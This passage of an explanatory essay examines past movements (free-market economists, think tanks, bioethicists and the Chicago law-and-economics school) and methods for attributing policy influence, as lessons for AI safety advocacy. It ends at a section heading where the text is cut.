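# Idea movements, talent networks and think tanks as precedents for AI safety strategy

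## Ideas, people and institutions as routes to policy influence

AI safety is research and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including harm from systems that people can no longer control. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities and look for training methods that make systems behave as their developers intend. Others in the field draft rules for the companies that build these systems and try to persuade governments to adopt them.

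AI safety is a young field with little political experience of its own to learn from. Its funders and strategists therefore study older movements that began small and later saw governments adopt some of what they wanted, such as those of free-market economists, conservative lawyers and arms-control scientists. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has paid for several such histories. Its *History of Philanthropy* page lists studies of the Pugwash conferences of scientists, nuclear nonproliferation, conservative giving to universities and the campaign for same-sex marriage. What a strategist should copy from these movements depends on whether their work produced the results or the results would have come anyway.

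### Four channels

A channel is a route by which a movement affects policy. There are four of them: ideas, people in posts, institutions and mass mobilization.

The philosopher Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* (1975) is a clear example of influence through ideas. Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2017) reports that when a grantmaker asked roughly 40 leaders of the animal welfare movement what had first drawn them in, more than half named that book. People can also influence policy by holding positions that give them a say in official decisions. By the time American government commissions and courts took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, a group of theologians and philosophers who called themselves bioethicists had become the recognized experts, and they shaped early laws and rulings. Institutions support such people's work and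 can continue it after any one of them leaves. The Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, hired researchers, ran workshops and published what soon became the field's leading journal. Mass mobilization relies on large numbers of supporters or voters. In 2008 California voters passed a ballot measure against the crates used for veal calves and pregnant pigs. Its drafters had also meant to ban battery cages for hens, but regulators read the text as permitting larger cages.

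In practice these routes overlap, because institutions pay people and people spread ideas. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded a second bioethics institute, which had 20 full-time scholars within three years. Early hires there wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent did, and the book was already available to instructors who needed a textbook. The donor, the institute, the authors and the book each deserve some of the credit.

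Staff who change jobs make it even harder to tell which organization produced a result. Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review about training programs that regularly lose their young writers and activists to more prominent organizations. The benefit of the training then appears in another organization's record.

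### When a proposal can become law

A movement may have all four channels working and still wait decades. Political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives one of the most widely used explanations. It divides policymaking into three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after an accident or complaints about an existing program. In the policy stream, analysts, academics and advocates work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from interest groups.

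A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three streams of problems, policies and politics. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) explains that this is the role of "policy entrepreneurs", who put time, energy and money into a change and persuade officials that their preferred solution fits a current problem.

Policy solutions often come before the problems they are used to solve. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that policymakers' attention tends to move to another subject before anyone can work out options from scratch, so someone has to prepare the proposal in advance. Even then, most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* describes the same approach from the advocate's side, where advocates draft a proposal, wait for the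 right problem, and attach one to the other.

Later scholars found the model too simple in several places, and *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews their work. Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that a crisis does not automatically open a window. Much depends on whether the causes of the harm are clear and whether organized groups are ready to use the event. Nicole Herweg and colleagues split the window in two, one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for getting it adopted. Vetoes and party numbers matter more in the second.

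Two of the studies in Signé's review concern AI. Schiff found in 2024 that public attention on social media to AI's economic effects led attention in the US Congress, but attention to its ethics did not. Khanal and colleagues argued in 2025 that the largest technology companies now work in all three streams at once, promoting some problems over others, offering their own products as solutions, and lobbying. If they are right, a movement that wants to regulate those companies cannot treat the streams as independent.

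Another problem is that many scholars who apply the model have failed to define or measure its terms consistently, as DeLeo and colleagues concede. For anyone who studies influence, "window" is the hardest of these terms to define. A historian who calls a period a window because a law passed during it hasn't explained why the law passed. To do that, the historian needs evidence of the opening that doesn't depend on the outcome.

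### The experts whom officials consult

Kingdon's entrepreneur can be anyone with persistence and access. Peter Haas, a scholar of international relations, described a narrower group. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", with an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common. They share principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain and therefore which policies would lead to which results. They agree on how to weigh evidence. They also have a common policy enterprise, a set of practices they direct at those problems in the belief that people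 will be better off for it.

Shared principled and causal beliefs distinguish such a community from a profession. Economists share methods but disagree about policy, so they do not qualify as a whole. A group of economists who agree on what causes inflation and what governments should do about it might qualify.

The process Haas describes starts with uncertainty. Officials who face a threat such as the loss of the ozone layer cannot tell what is in their country's interest, so they ask specialists, whose answers frame the problem and narrow the options. If specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes routine there. Haas did not claim that expertise overrides power. One contributor to the special issue, G. John Ikenberry, studied the economists who helped design the postwar economic order, and Haas concluded from his work that experts could agree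 only in areas removed from the political fight.

Later research made less use of the idea than it could have. As Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, most researchers studied only groups of scientists and single cases. With only one case, they had nothing to compare it with.

### Four attribution checks

Haas had in fact asked for comparison. His method was to identify a community's members and beliefs, trace their activities, look for credible outcomes that their influence had ruled out, and consider other explanations for what officials did. He also wanted researchers to compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and to examine policy before, during and after its activity. The method suits movements of any kind, and it reduces to four checks:

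- Timing: did the movement act before the change, and early enough to affect it?
- Comparison: did the officials, courts or countries that the movement reached change more than similar ones that it did not reach?
- Documentary trace: do drafts, minutes, letters or citations connect the movement's work to the decision?
- Rival causes: what else could have produced the same result, and how much does that leave for the movement to explain?

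All four checks are ways of estimating counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the movement. Nobody can observe the latter, so the checks can narrow the range of reasonable estimates but can't reduce it to a single one.

A campaign's success is poor evidence that its tactics worked, as two American campaigns show. Advocates of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over many years, agreed on the outlines of a plan in advance, brought likely opponents such as small business into talks, and won a law in 2010. Advocates of a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions worked on a similar scale for more than a decade, with the help of a former vice president's Oscar-winning film and the support of large companies, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Someone who studied only the health care campaign would have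 concluded that its tactics were the reason it won. Teles and Schmitt, who compare the two campaigns, acknowledge that the difference may have been "mainly a function of dumb luck". They add that many groups will claim to have been decisive in passing any law, and they consider it almost impossible to evaluate a single advocacy project. They are less pessimistic about evaluating whole organizations and fields.

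An invented case shows how the checks work. A think tank, which is an organization outside government that produces research and proposals meant to affect policy, publishes a plan for chemical warehouses that calls for a public register of dangerous stock, yearly inspections by outside engineers, and an exemption for sites that hold less than 40 tonnes. Eighteen months later a warehouse explodes. Within a year the province passes a law with a register, outside inspections and a 40-tonne exemption, and the think tank's director tells her donors that her staff changed the law.

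The timing seems to support the claim, since the plan came before the law. But an older draft in the ministry's archive already contained the register, so the think tank did not originate that part.

The investigator looks at four neighboring provinces for comparison, all with similar warehouses and as much public alarm about the explosion. All four pass laws creating registers. Only one also requires outside inspections, and it is the only one where the think tank had briefed legislators. This supports the director's case, but it is only one province, and her staff may have chosen it because legislators there already liked the idea.

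The documentary evidence is the strongest part of her case. Committee papers include two pages of the plan with a clerk's markings, and the 40-tonne figure appears in no earlier document. This establishes where the wording came from, but not that the committee would have done nothing without the plan.

The explosion is enough to explain why there was a law at all. The think tank may still deserve credit for the inspection rule, even though insurers had wanted outside inspections for years and pressed the minister for them after the explosion. The insurers lobbied just as hard in all the neighboring provinces, and three of those passed no such rule.

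So the think tank almost certainly supplied the exemption, probably made the inspections more likely, and had little to do with the existence of the law. In Kingdon's terms, it had a finished text ready when the policy window opened. How much this mattered depends on how many others also had a text ready.

### Muehlhauser's case studies for Open Philanthropy

Muehlhauser studied how young fields grow, especially where philanthropists had tried to make them grow. To find cases, he looked through the funder's earlier histories and a published almanac of American philanthropy, and asked colleagues for suggestions. He chose cases mostly by how similar they seemed to the field of research on risks from advanced AI, as the funder saw it in mid-2016, and by whether useful sources were available. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories for the project and wrote up his impressions.

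The case studies vary in reliability. He investigated bioethics fairly thoroughly, but called his investigations of the rest, including neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement and American environmentalism, "quicker and more impressionistic", and warned that his impressions of these were even more likely to be mistaken. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and largely adopted the account in a single book by Steven Teles. The basis for comparison is also out of date, because AI safety in 2026 has its own fellowships, institutes and laboratory staff, and so doesn't closely resemble a field just starting out.

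He mainly concluded that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, and that these often work. He chose his cases for their similarity and good sources, so they cannot show how often these methods work, even though he included two fields that barely grew, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. He also found that fields differ greatly in how much they grew through deliberate effort rather than outside events. He suspected that the biggest reason for neoliberalism's success was its appeal to business.

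Bioethics, his best-researched case, shows how much the checks can leave unresolved. Donors and other early funders spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Muehlhauser judged that they likely played a major role in remaking medical ethics, and the timing fits. But a 2013 history by Baker, which he quotes, observes that heart transplants and similar innovations unsettled medical ethics in Europe as much as in the United States. European medical societies had kept their authority over the subject, and bioethicists there remained second-tier figures. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. The American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience, and outsiders filled the gap. That gap is a serious alternative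 to the funding as an explanation, though Baker's comparison can't separate the two because nobody spent comparable sums in a country where doctors had kept their authority over ethics.

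## Persuading intellectuals through the Mont Pelerin Society and think tanks

In the 1940s free-market economics was out of fashion in most Western countries. By the 1980s the British and American governments had adopted much of its program. Kerry Vaughan later presented this rise as a lesson for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Effective altruism gave AI safety some of its early money and staff.

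The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek set out the economists' strategy in *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949). He explained why he thought intellectuals determine what governments do a generation later, and how liberals could win them over. He used "liberal" in the European sense, for people who want free markets and limited government.

### Hayek's argument

Hayek began by arguing that socialism had never started as a working-class movement. Theorists devised it, intellectuals took it up, and workers accepted it only after long persuasion. In every country that had moved toward socialism, he said, socialist ideals had guided the more active intellectuals for years before they guided politics. They were guiding these intellectuals in Germany by the end of the nineteenth century, and in England and France by about the First World War.

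He used "intellectuals" to mean "secondhand dealers in ideas", people who pass on ideas they did not originate. He listed journalists, teachers, ministers, radio commentators, novelists and cartoonists, as well as scientists and doctors who speak on subjects outside their own. Such people need to be able to talk and write about many subjects, and to hold a position in which they hear of new ideas before their audience does. They don't need to be experts, or even especially intelligent.

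Intellectuals get their power from deciding which facts and opinions the public hears, since most people learn about events and ideas only through them. Their employers can't do much about this, because they hire intellectuals for knowledge they lack themselves. Hayek thought this was how newspapers owned by capitalists had come to spread socialist opinions. He also wrote that most of his fellow economists had always opposed socialism and protective tariffs, but that the public heard mainly from a minority of doubtful standing.

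Intellectuals know little about most of the questions they discuss, so they judge a new idea by how well it fits their general picture of the world. Engineers had successfully used planning to control natural forces, and planning society seemed the obvious next step. Specialists could not weaken that presumption by proving that one plan would fail. They had to explain why planning worked so well in engineering but would not work in society, and Hayek admitted that nobody had yet done this satisfactorily.

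Hayek explained the socialists' success without accusing them of bad faith. He argued that able people who are content with society can do well in many careers, while discontented ones have their best chance of influence in writing and teaching, so the intellectual professions attract critics. Socialists also offered a picture of a future society, whereas liberals had won their main demands in the nineteenth century and turned to details. The liberals who still influenced officials and businessmen kept that influence by being "practical".

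Hayek therefore asked for "a liberal Utopia", a program not limited to what was politically possible. The people developing it would have to resist offers of power, hold to their principles however remote success seemed, and leave compromises to politicians. He thought free trade might still excite people, but "reasonable freedom of trade" would not. He also warned that a liberal who accepted the support of businessmen would almost certainly lose credit with the intellectuals he needed.

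The historical premise is the weakest. Hayek considered only countries that had moved toward socialism, so he could not tell how often intellectuals adopt an idea that then fails. He also set no limit on how long an idea could take to succeed, so a believer can always say that an unsuccessful one needs more time.

### From a Paris colloquium to a Washington manual

Hayek was already acting on this plan when he published it. In 1938 the French philosopher Louis Rougier had brought 26 intellectuals to Paris to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. They wanted an alternative to both socialism and nineteenth-century laissez-faire, and one of them, Alexander Rüstow, named it "neoliberalism". The group formed a committee and met again in January 1939, but stopped when war broke out, according to *Scaling the Heights* (Butler 2022), a short history that the Mont Pelerin Society's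 board requested. The Paris meeting gave Hayek a model for a later meeting and colleagues who would help him found the society, including Ludwig von Mises and Wilhelm Röpke.

The money for that later meeting came together partly by luck. A Swiss businessman, Albert Hunold, had been raising funds for a journal that Röpke wanted to start. When he raised too little, he suggested spending the money on Hayek's conference instead, which covered the Europeans' costs. To fund the Americans, Hayek could draw on the fame of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), his warning that economic planning could end in dictatorship. The William Volker Fund, the foundation of a Kansas City furniture manufacturer, agreed to pay for the Americans, who numbered 17 according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *William Volker Fund*. Hayek told the conference that his finding the funds was "purely accidental", according to the record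 quoted in *A Special Meeting* (2020).

The conference took place in April 1947 in the Swiss village of Mont-Pèlerin. According to the reference article *Mont Pelerin Society*, most of the 39 participants were economists and only three were journalists. Hayek had gathered people who originate ideas and very few who pass them on. In the Mont Pelerin Society's *Statement of Aims* (1947), the founders renounced propaganda, party allegiance and any "hampering orthodoxy". Members have kept to this. They meet, read papers and argue, and the society has no offices, endowment or official views.

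The Mont Pelerin Society's results are correspondingly hard to trace. Max Hartwell, a historian and former president of the society, wrote that it had "no demonstrably proven role in world affairs". Butler agrees that this is still true, but two pages later credits the society with a "crucial role" in the battle of ideas. He names members who became ministers, central bankers and heads of government, and others who won Nobel prizes. This list is weak evidence of the society's influence, because members nominate new members and have good reason to choose people who are already eminent.

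The Volker Fund's other grants had more tangible results. By the late 1940s it was spending about $1 million a year on free-market projects, according to *Mountain Views*, a review in The Nation of historian Angus Burgin's *The Great Persuasion*. The fund helped pay Hayek's salary at the University of Chicago for ten years and did the same for Mises at New York University. It also helped bring Aaron Director to Chicago, where he became a founder of law and economics, the use of economic analysis to explain and judge legal rules.

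Antony Fisher, a British businessman, set out to reach the secondhand dealers directly. Hayek had invited him to the 1947 meeting, but he could not attend. By Fisher's account, he had read a shortened version of *The Road to Serfdom* in *Reader's Digest*, visited Hayek in London and told him he meant to enter politics. Hayek advised him to start a research institute instead. Fisher made a fortune from chicken farming and in 1955 founded the Institute of Economic Affairs, whose staff commissioned short, readable papers by economists for teachers, students and journalists. In 1981 he set up what is now the Atlas Network to help people in other countries start similar institutes. *The Global Spread of Think Tanks and Economic Freedom* counts nearly 500 free-market think tanks in nearly 100 countries, though some are older than Atlas.

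The Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank that conservative activists started in 1973, worked on a much shorter timescale. Its staff wrote mainly for members of Congress and officials. They produced *Mandate for Leadership*, a manual of roughly 1,100 pages and 2,000 recommendations, for the Reagan administration that took office in 1981. Heritage later claimed that the administration had carried out or begun about 60 percent of the recommendations within a year. This is limited evidence of the manual's influence, because nobody knows how many of them a Republican administration would have adopted without it.

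Heritage's leaders regarded themselves as Hayek's followers. Edwin Feulner, its president for decades, wrote the foreword to an edition of Hayek's essay from the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). But a manual for incoming officials is the sort of practical work that Hayek had told liberal thinkers to leave to others.

### The crises of the 1970s

In the usual account, neoliberals' years of preparation brought them influence when the postwar economic order broke down. Muehlhauser, in his case studies for Open Philanthropy, points to stagflation (high inflation combined with high unemployment) in Western economies and the collapse of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. Many people blamed Keynesian economics, which relied on taxing and spending to keep economies steady, and neoliberals had an alternative ready. Margaret Thatcher and Reagan won elections, and economists trained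 at Chicago remade Chile's economy. *The historiography of ‘neo-liberalism’* likewise treats the crisis as the moment when the free-market dissenters got their chance.

Milton Friedman, the Chicago economist who attended the 1947 meeting, gave the best-known version of this idea in a 1982 preface to his book *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw the economist's task as keeping alternatives available until politicians needed them. Kingdon described a very similar idea, the policy window, two years later.

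It also differs from Hayek's 1949 view that general acceptance was "almost automatic and irresistible" once the more active intellectuals had accepted a set of beliefs. Friedman made the outcome depend on an event that no movement controls. The timing fits Friedman's account better, since the free-market economists had published their main ideas by the early 1960s but saw few of them adopted until inflation rose.

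The clearest match between an idea and a decision is in monetary policy. Friedman had argued for years that governments could stop inflation only by limiting the quantity of money. In 1979 the US Federal Reserve began to target the growth of the money supply directly, and in 1980 the Thatcher government published its own targets for money growth. Both gave up the approach within the decade, when the link between money and prices proved less stable than Friedman had expected. His proposal was available when officials wanted one, and it influenced policy for several years.

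### Whether business interests explain the success

Muehlhauser thinks this account leaves out the most important factor. Neoliberal policies were likely to benefit and flatter large companies and rich people, who promoted the ideas aggressively, especially from the 1970s on, both directly and through their foundations. If that is why the ideas won, he argues, the neoliberals' methods may do much less for a movement whose proposals have no such natural backers.

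The early reception of *The Road to Serfdom* supports him. The editor of *Reader's Digest* kept Hayek's attacks on totalitarianism and cut the passages in which he conceded that a minimum wage might be compatible with competition. Readers ordered a million reprints, and many orders came from companies that gave the copies to their employees. General Electric printed a cartoon version in its corporate publication.

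Burgin's book predates Muehlhauser's objection but contains evidence against its cruder forms. As The Nation reports, Burgin found that the early members had many doubts about capitalism. Frank Knight, a Chicago economist, and Röpke both feared that unregulated markets would damage moral values. Hayek's book accepted social insurance and limits on pollution and working hours, and he worried that applause from businessmen was ruining him as a scholar. People writing to please donors would not have expressed such doubts. The Nation's reviewer, who admires the book, counters that the founders were less isolated than they believed, because parts of the business world supported them from the start and they accepted that support despite their qualms.

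Muehlhauser's objection is about why some of the founders' beliefs spread, whereas Burgin's evidence only covers what they believed. Businesses could have determined which beliefs spread by paying to distribute the ones they liked, without dictating what anyone wrote. The cuts in *Reader's Digest* fit this explanation, as does the fact that Friedman, who had none of the founders' reservations about markets, became the movement's most famous voice.

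One way to test the explanation is to look at free-market proposals that business had less reason to want. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman called for lower top tax rates and an end to the licensing of doctors. Reagan cut the top federal income tax rate from 70 to 28 percent, but every American state still licenses doctors. But Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 even though most large carriers opposed it. Business support seems to have helped a great deal but not to have been necessary.

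The Hewlett Foundation has since tried the same method to replace neoliberalism, spending $60 million on scholars and institutions. The historian Quinn Slobodian has described the project, and a member of the Mont Pelerin Society discusses it for Econlib. In 2019 the foundation supported a special issue of the journal *Democracy*, and less than two years later several contributors held posts in the Biden administration. This shows that a program hostile to large companies can find a rich patron and reach government quickly. But some of those contributors already ran well-known institutes, and a Democratic president might well have appointed them without the grants.

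### Think tanks in the American states

The United States offers a rare chance to compare places with more and less think-tank activity. In 1985 it had five free-market think tanks that worked on the policy of a single state, and about 25 years later it had 55. Leeson, Ryan and Williamson (2012), in *Think tanks*, used tax filings to measure what 51 of them spent per 1,000 residents in 45 states from 1997 to 2009. They compared this with eight outcomes that the think tanks hoped to lower:

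- the sales tax rate and the bottom and top rates of income tax
- total state spending per resident, and spending on education and on welfare
- the number of state employees and their wages

Their model was: policy in state *i* and year *t* = a constant + β × think-tank spending in state *i* and year *t* − *j* + a state effect + a year effect + an error term. The state effect absorbs lasting differences between states, and the year effect absorbs changes common to all of them. A negative β would mean that policy moved in the hoped-for direction *j* years after a state's think tanks spent more, where *j* is one, two, three or four.

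Only two of the 32 estimates of β were statistically significant, even at the lenient 10 percent level, and about three would be expected by chance alone. Both concerned the sales tax, and they pointed in opposite directions. When Leeson and colleagues added controls for state income or for Republican strength in the legislature, all the sales tax estimates pointed toward lower rates, and some were significant. Donations to state candidates from anti-tax and conservative groups were more strongly linked to policy, though not always in the direction the donors would have wanted.

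These results do not rule out an effect from the think tanks. The average state's think tanks spent only about ten cents per resident a year, while state governments spent about $4,400. Given the reported estimate and margin of error for a two-year delay, another ten cents per resident could have been associated with anything from roughly $150 less state spending per resident to $50 more. Even half of a $150 reduction would have been a remarkable return on ten cents.

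The study also examined opinion, which is closer to what Hayek cared about. In states where think tanks spent more in 1997–2002, survey respondents in 2003–2008 held more pro-market views on welfare and government intervention. Spending accounted for 15 percent of the variation between states on welfare and 21 percent on intervention, but had no significant link with views on taxes. These comparisons cover at most 40 states and do not adjust for lasting differences between them, so donors may have given more where people already favored markets. Leeson and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational and that 13 years may be too short to detect a change that takes decades.

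### Splits within the society

Hayek hoped that a society without an orthodoxy could agree on a renewed liberalism, but by around 1960 the members had quarreled so badly that the society almost collapsed. Röpke was among those who resigned, complaining that it had stopped questioning older free-market beliefs. Friedman became president in 1970 and considered closing it because he thought the meetings had turned into pleasant "tourist attractions".

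Members later split over what to do after the Cold War. In *Hayek's Bastards* (2025), Slobodian argues that some saw its end as another defeat because, although communism had fallen, Western governments were taking up environmental protection, feminism and racial equality, which these members regarded as new threats to capitalism. Some of them allied with writers who claimed that races differ in intelligence and in their fitness for free markets. Hayek had thought that people's evolved loyalty to their own group was an obstacle to trade with strangers, but these followers wanted to use it to defend capitalism. Slobodian traces part of today's populist right to them.

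The reviewer finds the thesis interesting but objects that Slobodian does not explain how the ideas reached the mainstream. Slobodian documents who knew whom, and a historian who searches long enough can connect almost any two people. The same objection applies to admiring histories that trace a line from Mont Pelerin to Thatcher through a series of friendships.

### Applying the four checks

**Timing** is better evidence that the ideas influenced governments than that the organizations did. The economists published their main proposals well before governments changed course. But Heritage published its manual and Fisher set up Atlas in 1981, after Thatcher and Reagan had won. Their opponents also began some of the changes. A Labour finance minister announced a target for British money growth in 1976, and President Jimmy Carter signed the airline deregulation law and appointed Paul Volcker,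 the Federal Reserve chairman who turned to monetary targets.

Comparisons between countries are suggestive at best. *The Global Spread of Think Tanks and Economic Freedom* associates a longer think-tank presence with larger increases in a country's economic freedom score over five and ten years. But free-market institutes are also easier to start in countries that are opening their economies, so the influence could run the other way. France had high inflation in the 1970s too, but in 1981 it elected a Socialist president, François Mitterrand, who nationalized banks and large firms, so the crisis did not by itself determine which way voters turned. In 1983, pressure on the currency pushed his government toward austerity, the opposite of what it had promised when it came to power.

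There is good documentary evidence of the movement's funding and people, but little of its influence on decisions. Geoffrey Howe, Thatcher's first finance minister, belonged to the Mont Pelerin Society, and Thatcher gave a peerage to Ralph Harris, who had run the Institute of Economic Affairs. These facts show that her government had contact with the movement and that she was grateful to it. Apart from monetary targets, few major policies can be traced through documents to a particular author.

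There are strong **rival explanations** for the turn to free-market policy. Inflation can explain why governments abandoned their old policies, and business funding can explain much of why free-market proposals were available to replace them. The movement most likely shaped the content of some policies and supplied respected economists who could defend them.

There is little sign that the strategy succeeded as Hayek intended. The society member who writes for Econlib recalls that most journalists and schoolteachers were still socialists at the height of Thatcher's and Reagan's power. If he is right, governments adopted much of the program while most of the secondhand dealers in ideas still rejected it.

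## Teaching economics to judges and the change in US antitrust law

In the 1960s, American courts used antitrust law, the law against monopolies and agreements not to compete, to protect small firms as well as keep prices down. By the mid-1980s, judges and officials mostly asked whether consumers would pay more. Economists and lawyers from the University of Chicago had been arguing for this change since the 1950s. One of the lawyers, Henry Manne, ran an economics course that almost half of federal judges attended. The course is easier to evaluate than the Mont Pelerin Society because researchers know which judges went and when, and can compare their rulings before and after the course.

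### Antitrust law in the 1960s

The two main antitrust statutes are short and define so little that judges largely decide what they forbid. The Sherman Act (1890) bans monopolization and agreements that restrain trade, and the Clayton Act (1914) bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) bring cases. Private parties can also sue, and those who win can collect three times their losses.

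In *Brown Shoe* (1962) the Supreme Court ruled against a shoe manufacturer's purchase of a retail chain that sold less than 2 percent of the country's shoes. Chief Justice Earl Warren accepted that large chains could sell more cheaply, but wrote that Congress had wanted to protect small, locally owned businesses even if prices were sometimes higher as a result. In *Von's Grocery* (1966) the Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles supermarket chains that together had 7.5 percent of the city's grocery sales, mainly because small grocers were disappearing. Justice Potter Stewart complained in dissent that the only consistent rule in merger cases was that "the Government always wins".

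Judges of that time thought they were taking economics into account. Hovenkamp notes in *Antimonopoly Antitrust Metrics* that Justice William Brennan defended a 1963 ruling against a bank merger as "fully consonant with economic theory". Many economists then believed that when a few firms dominated a market, they could keep prices high without even meeting. Officials turned this belief into numerical limits on mergers. For example, under the 1968 merger guidelines, if the four largest firms held at least 75 percent of a market, a firm with 15 percent could not buy one with even 1 percent (Lancieri, Posner and Zingales, 2022, *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement*).

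### The Chicago critique

The Volker Fund helped bring Aaron Director to Chicago, where he taught antitrust with the lawyer Edward Levi. Students recalled that Levi spent four days a week explaining the logic of the court decisions, and Director used the fifth to explain why they didn't make sense. Director published little, but he taught students to ask how a firm would profit from a business practice before condemning it.

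For example, suppose the only maker of a printer requires its customers to buy its ink as well. Courts thought such a firm was using one monopoly to gain another. But if a customer will pay at most 100 for the printer and ink together, a firm that charges 20 more for ink must charge 20 less for the printer. Director's students concluded that the firm must usually have some other reason for the requirement, such as protecting its machines from bad ink. Later economists showed that this argument depends on its assumptions. The requirement can be profitable, for instance, if it keeps a rival ink maker too small to survive.

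Robert Bork, who had studied under Director, gave the critique its best-known form in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that courts were protecting inefficient firms at their customers' expense. He thought the law should forbid price-fixing and mergers that create very large market shares, and allow most other conduct. He also claimed that Congress passed the Sherman Act solely to benefit consumers, which many historians dispute.

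### One merger under different rules

This critique led to the consumer welfare standard, which holds that courts should judge conduct by its effect on consumers, mainly through price and output. Posner (2023), in *The Role of Consumer Welfare in Merger Enforcement*, gives an example where this matters. Two firms each charge 10 for a product that costs them 5 to make. If they merge, their cost falls to 2 and their price to 8. The merged firm has more market power, since its margin rises from 5 to 6, but its customers pay less.

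Suppose the two firms together sell 100 units at a price of 10, and sell 10 more units for each 1 they cut from the price. A second, less favorable merger lowers the cost only to 4 and raises the price to 11.

| | No merger | First merger | Second merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Cost per unit | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Units sold | 100 | 120 | 90 |
| Firms' profit | 500 | 720 | 630 |
| Buyers' gain or loss | – | +220 | −95 |

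If the firms' market shares were above the limits in the 1968 guidelines, officials would have opposed both mergers without asking about the price. Under the consumer welfare standard, they would allow the first and oppose the second. Bork's own measure would favor both because it also counted gains to the firm's owners, who gain 130 in the second merger while buyers lose 95. He called this measure "consumer welfare" too, which has caused confusion ever since.

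The standard also requires a forecast. Nobody knows in advance whether the cost will fall to 2, and the firms that want to merge have a strong incentive to predict that it will. Lancieri and colleagues cite studies of completed mergers that found higher prices, or smaller savings than the firms had promised.

### From *GTE Sylvania* to the 1982 guidelines

The Supreme Court first clearly adopted Chicago reasoning in *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977). Sylvania, a television maker with a very small market share, allowed each dealer to sell only from approved locations. A 1967 precedent made this automatically illegal. The Court overruled it, reasoning that a dealer who faces less competition from other Sylvania dealers has more reason to advertise and offer repairs, which may help the brand compete with larger ones. Judges would now weigh the harms and benefits of such restrictions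 case by case, an approach called the rule of reason. Plaintiffs rarely win under it. The law professor Michael Carrier reviewed 222 rule-of-reason cases and found that plaintiffs had lost 221.

In *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979), buyers of hearing aids sued manufacturers over price-fixing. The Court held that people who had merely paid too much could sue for damages, which made antitrust suits easier to bring. Bork's phrase entered the Court's opinions in this case, when Chief Justice Warren Burger cited his book and wrote that Congress had designed the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription".

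William Baxter, a law professor whom President Reagan chose to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, replaced the merger guidelines in 1982. His staff defined a market by asking which products a single seller would have to control before it could profitably raise prices. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. The supermarkets in *Von's Grocery* had a combined share of 7.5 percent, so their merger could have added at most 2 × 3.75 × 3.75, or about 28 points. Under the 1982 guidelines, officials would ordinarily not challenge a merger that added fewer than 50. The Court had ruled against those supermarkets, and Congress had not changed the relevant part of the statute since.

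### Manne's courses and Olin's grants

Manne had studied law at Chicago and wanted lawyers to learn economics from economists. In 1971 he started a summer course for law professors, and in 1974 he founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami. The center opened a course for federal judges in 1976.

Manne raised the money from companies, and antitrust was his selling point. In an account that Steven Teles recorded, Manne stressed the subject in letters to eleven major corporations. Ten sent $10,000 each within weeks, and the last followed soon after. A Washington Post reporter counted 105 corporate contributors in 1980 and remarked that at almost any time one of them had a case before a federal judge.

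The center paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel and invited their families. The course at first lasted three weeks, with classes six days a week from nine in the morning until sometimes after ten at night. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and other free-market economists, but also the liberal Paul Samuelson, who mostly talked about personal investing. George Priest, who often taught there, recalled that Manne gave liberal economists subjects on which they could do little harm.

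Judges of both parties praised the course. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the future Supreme Court justice, called the instruction "far more intense than the Florida sun". Robert Carter, a trial judge who described himself as a social progressive, thought the lecturers held Neanderthal views on race but said they had taught him to measure what a social good costs. Forty percent of federal judges had attended by 1990.

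The John M. Olin Foundation, endowed by a chemicals and ammunition manufacturer, supported Manne's center and then paid for law and economics programs at elite law schools, including Chicago, Harvard, Yale, Stanford and Columbia. The programs included professorships, student fellowships and workshops. John J. Miller, who wrote a history of the foundation, put its spending on the field at about $68 million by the time it closed in 2005. James Piereson, its director, told the New York Times that he had seen law and economics as a way into the law schools, because he thought economic analysis tends to make people more conservative. Professors could accept the money without endorsing that aim, since the subject was respectable and the foundation didn't dictate their conclusions. The effect of the grants is hard to separate from the field's own growth, because Chicago and Yale had leading scholars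 in it before the grants began.

### Measuring what the judges learned

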